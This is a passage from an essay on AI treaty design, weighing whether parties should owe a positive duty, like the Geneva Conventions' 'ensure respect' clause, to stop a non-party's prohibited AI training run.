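The best argument against the full positive duty is that it could divide the parties when they most need to act together. If N starts a prohibited run and thirty parties owe reasonable efforts to stop it, each can accuse the others of doing too little, which could produce dozens of disputes inside the treaty. A government that wanted to leave could cite its partners' weak response as a reason. A new AI treaty might not survive such quarrels, whereas the Geneva Conventions can withstand them because every state has joined and hardly any would consider leaving.

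The duty could also discourage states from joining the treaty. The United States has rejected the external duty under Common Article 1 for years, and it is unlikely to accept a similar one about AI, where its companies and allies would be the first to face demands. Countries that trade heavily with a likely non-party would also hesitate to join.

An AI treaty also has less need for a general duty than the Geneva Conventions did in 1949. The Conventions have no standing body that can order an inspection or respond to a violation, so lawyers have relied on a vague phrase, "ensure respect", for much of their enforcement. The drafters of an AI treaty can create such a body and write exact rules on chips, rented computing and reporting. A government can tell in advance whether an action would comply with those rules, which it can rarely do with a duty to use its influence.

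This argument does not apply to the negative duty, because a treaty that let its parties supply prohibited projects abroad would defeat its own purpose. It also relies too heavily on exact rules, because negotiators will not foresee every way of helping a project or every kind of pressure that might stop one, and AI changes faster than states can amend a treaty. A general duty would cover some of what they missed.

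That benefit is modest. If a country that makes the chips or trains the largest models refused to join because of the positive duty, the other parties should drop the duty, because they could do far more about N with that country in the treaty.
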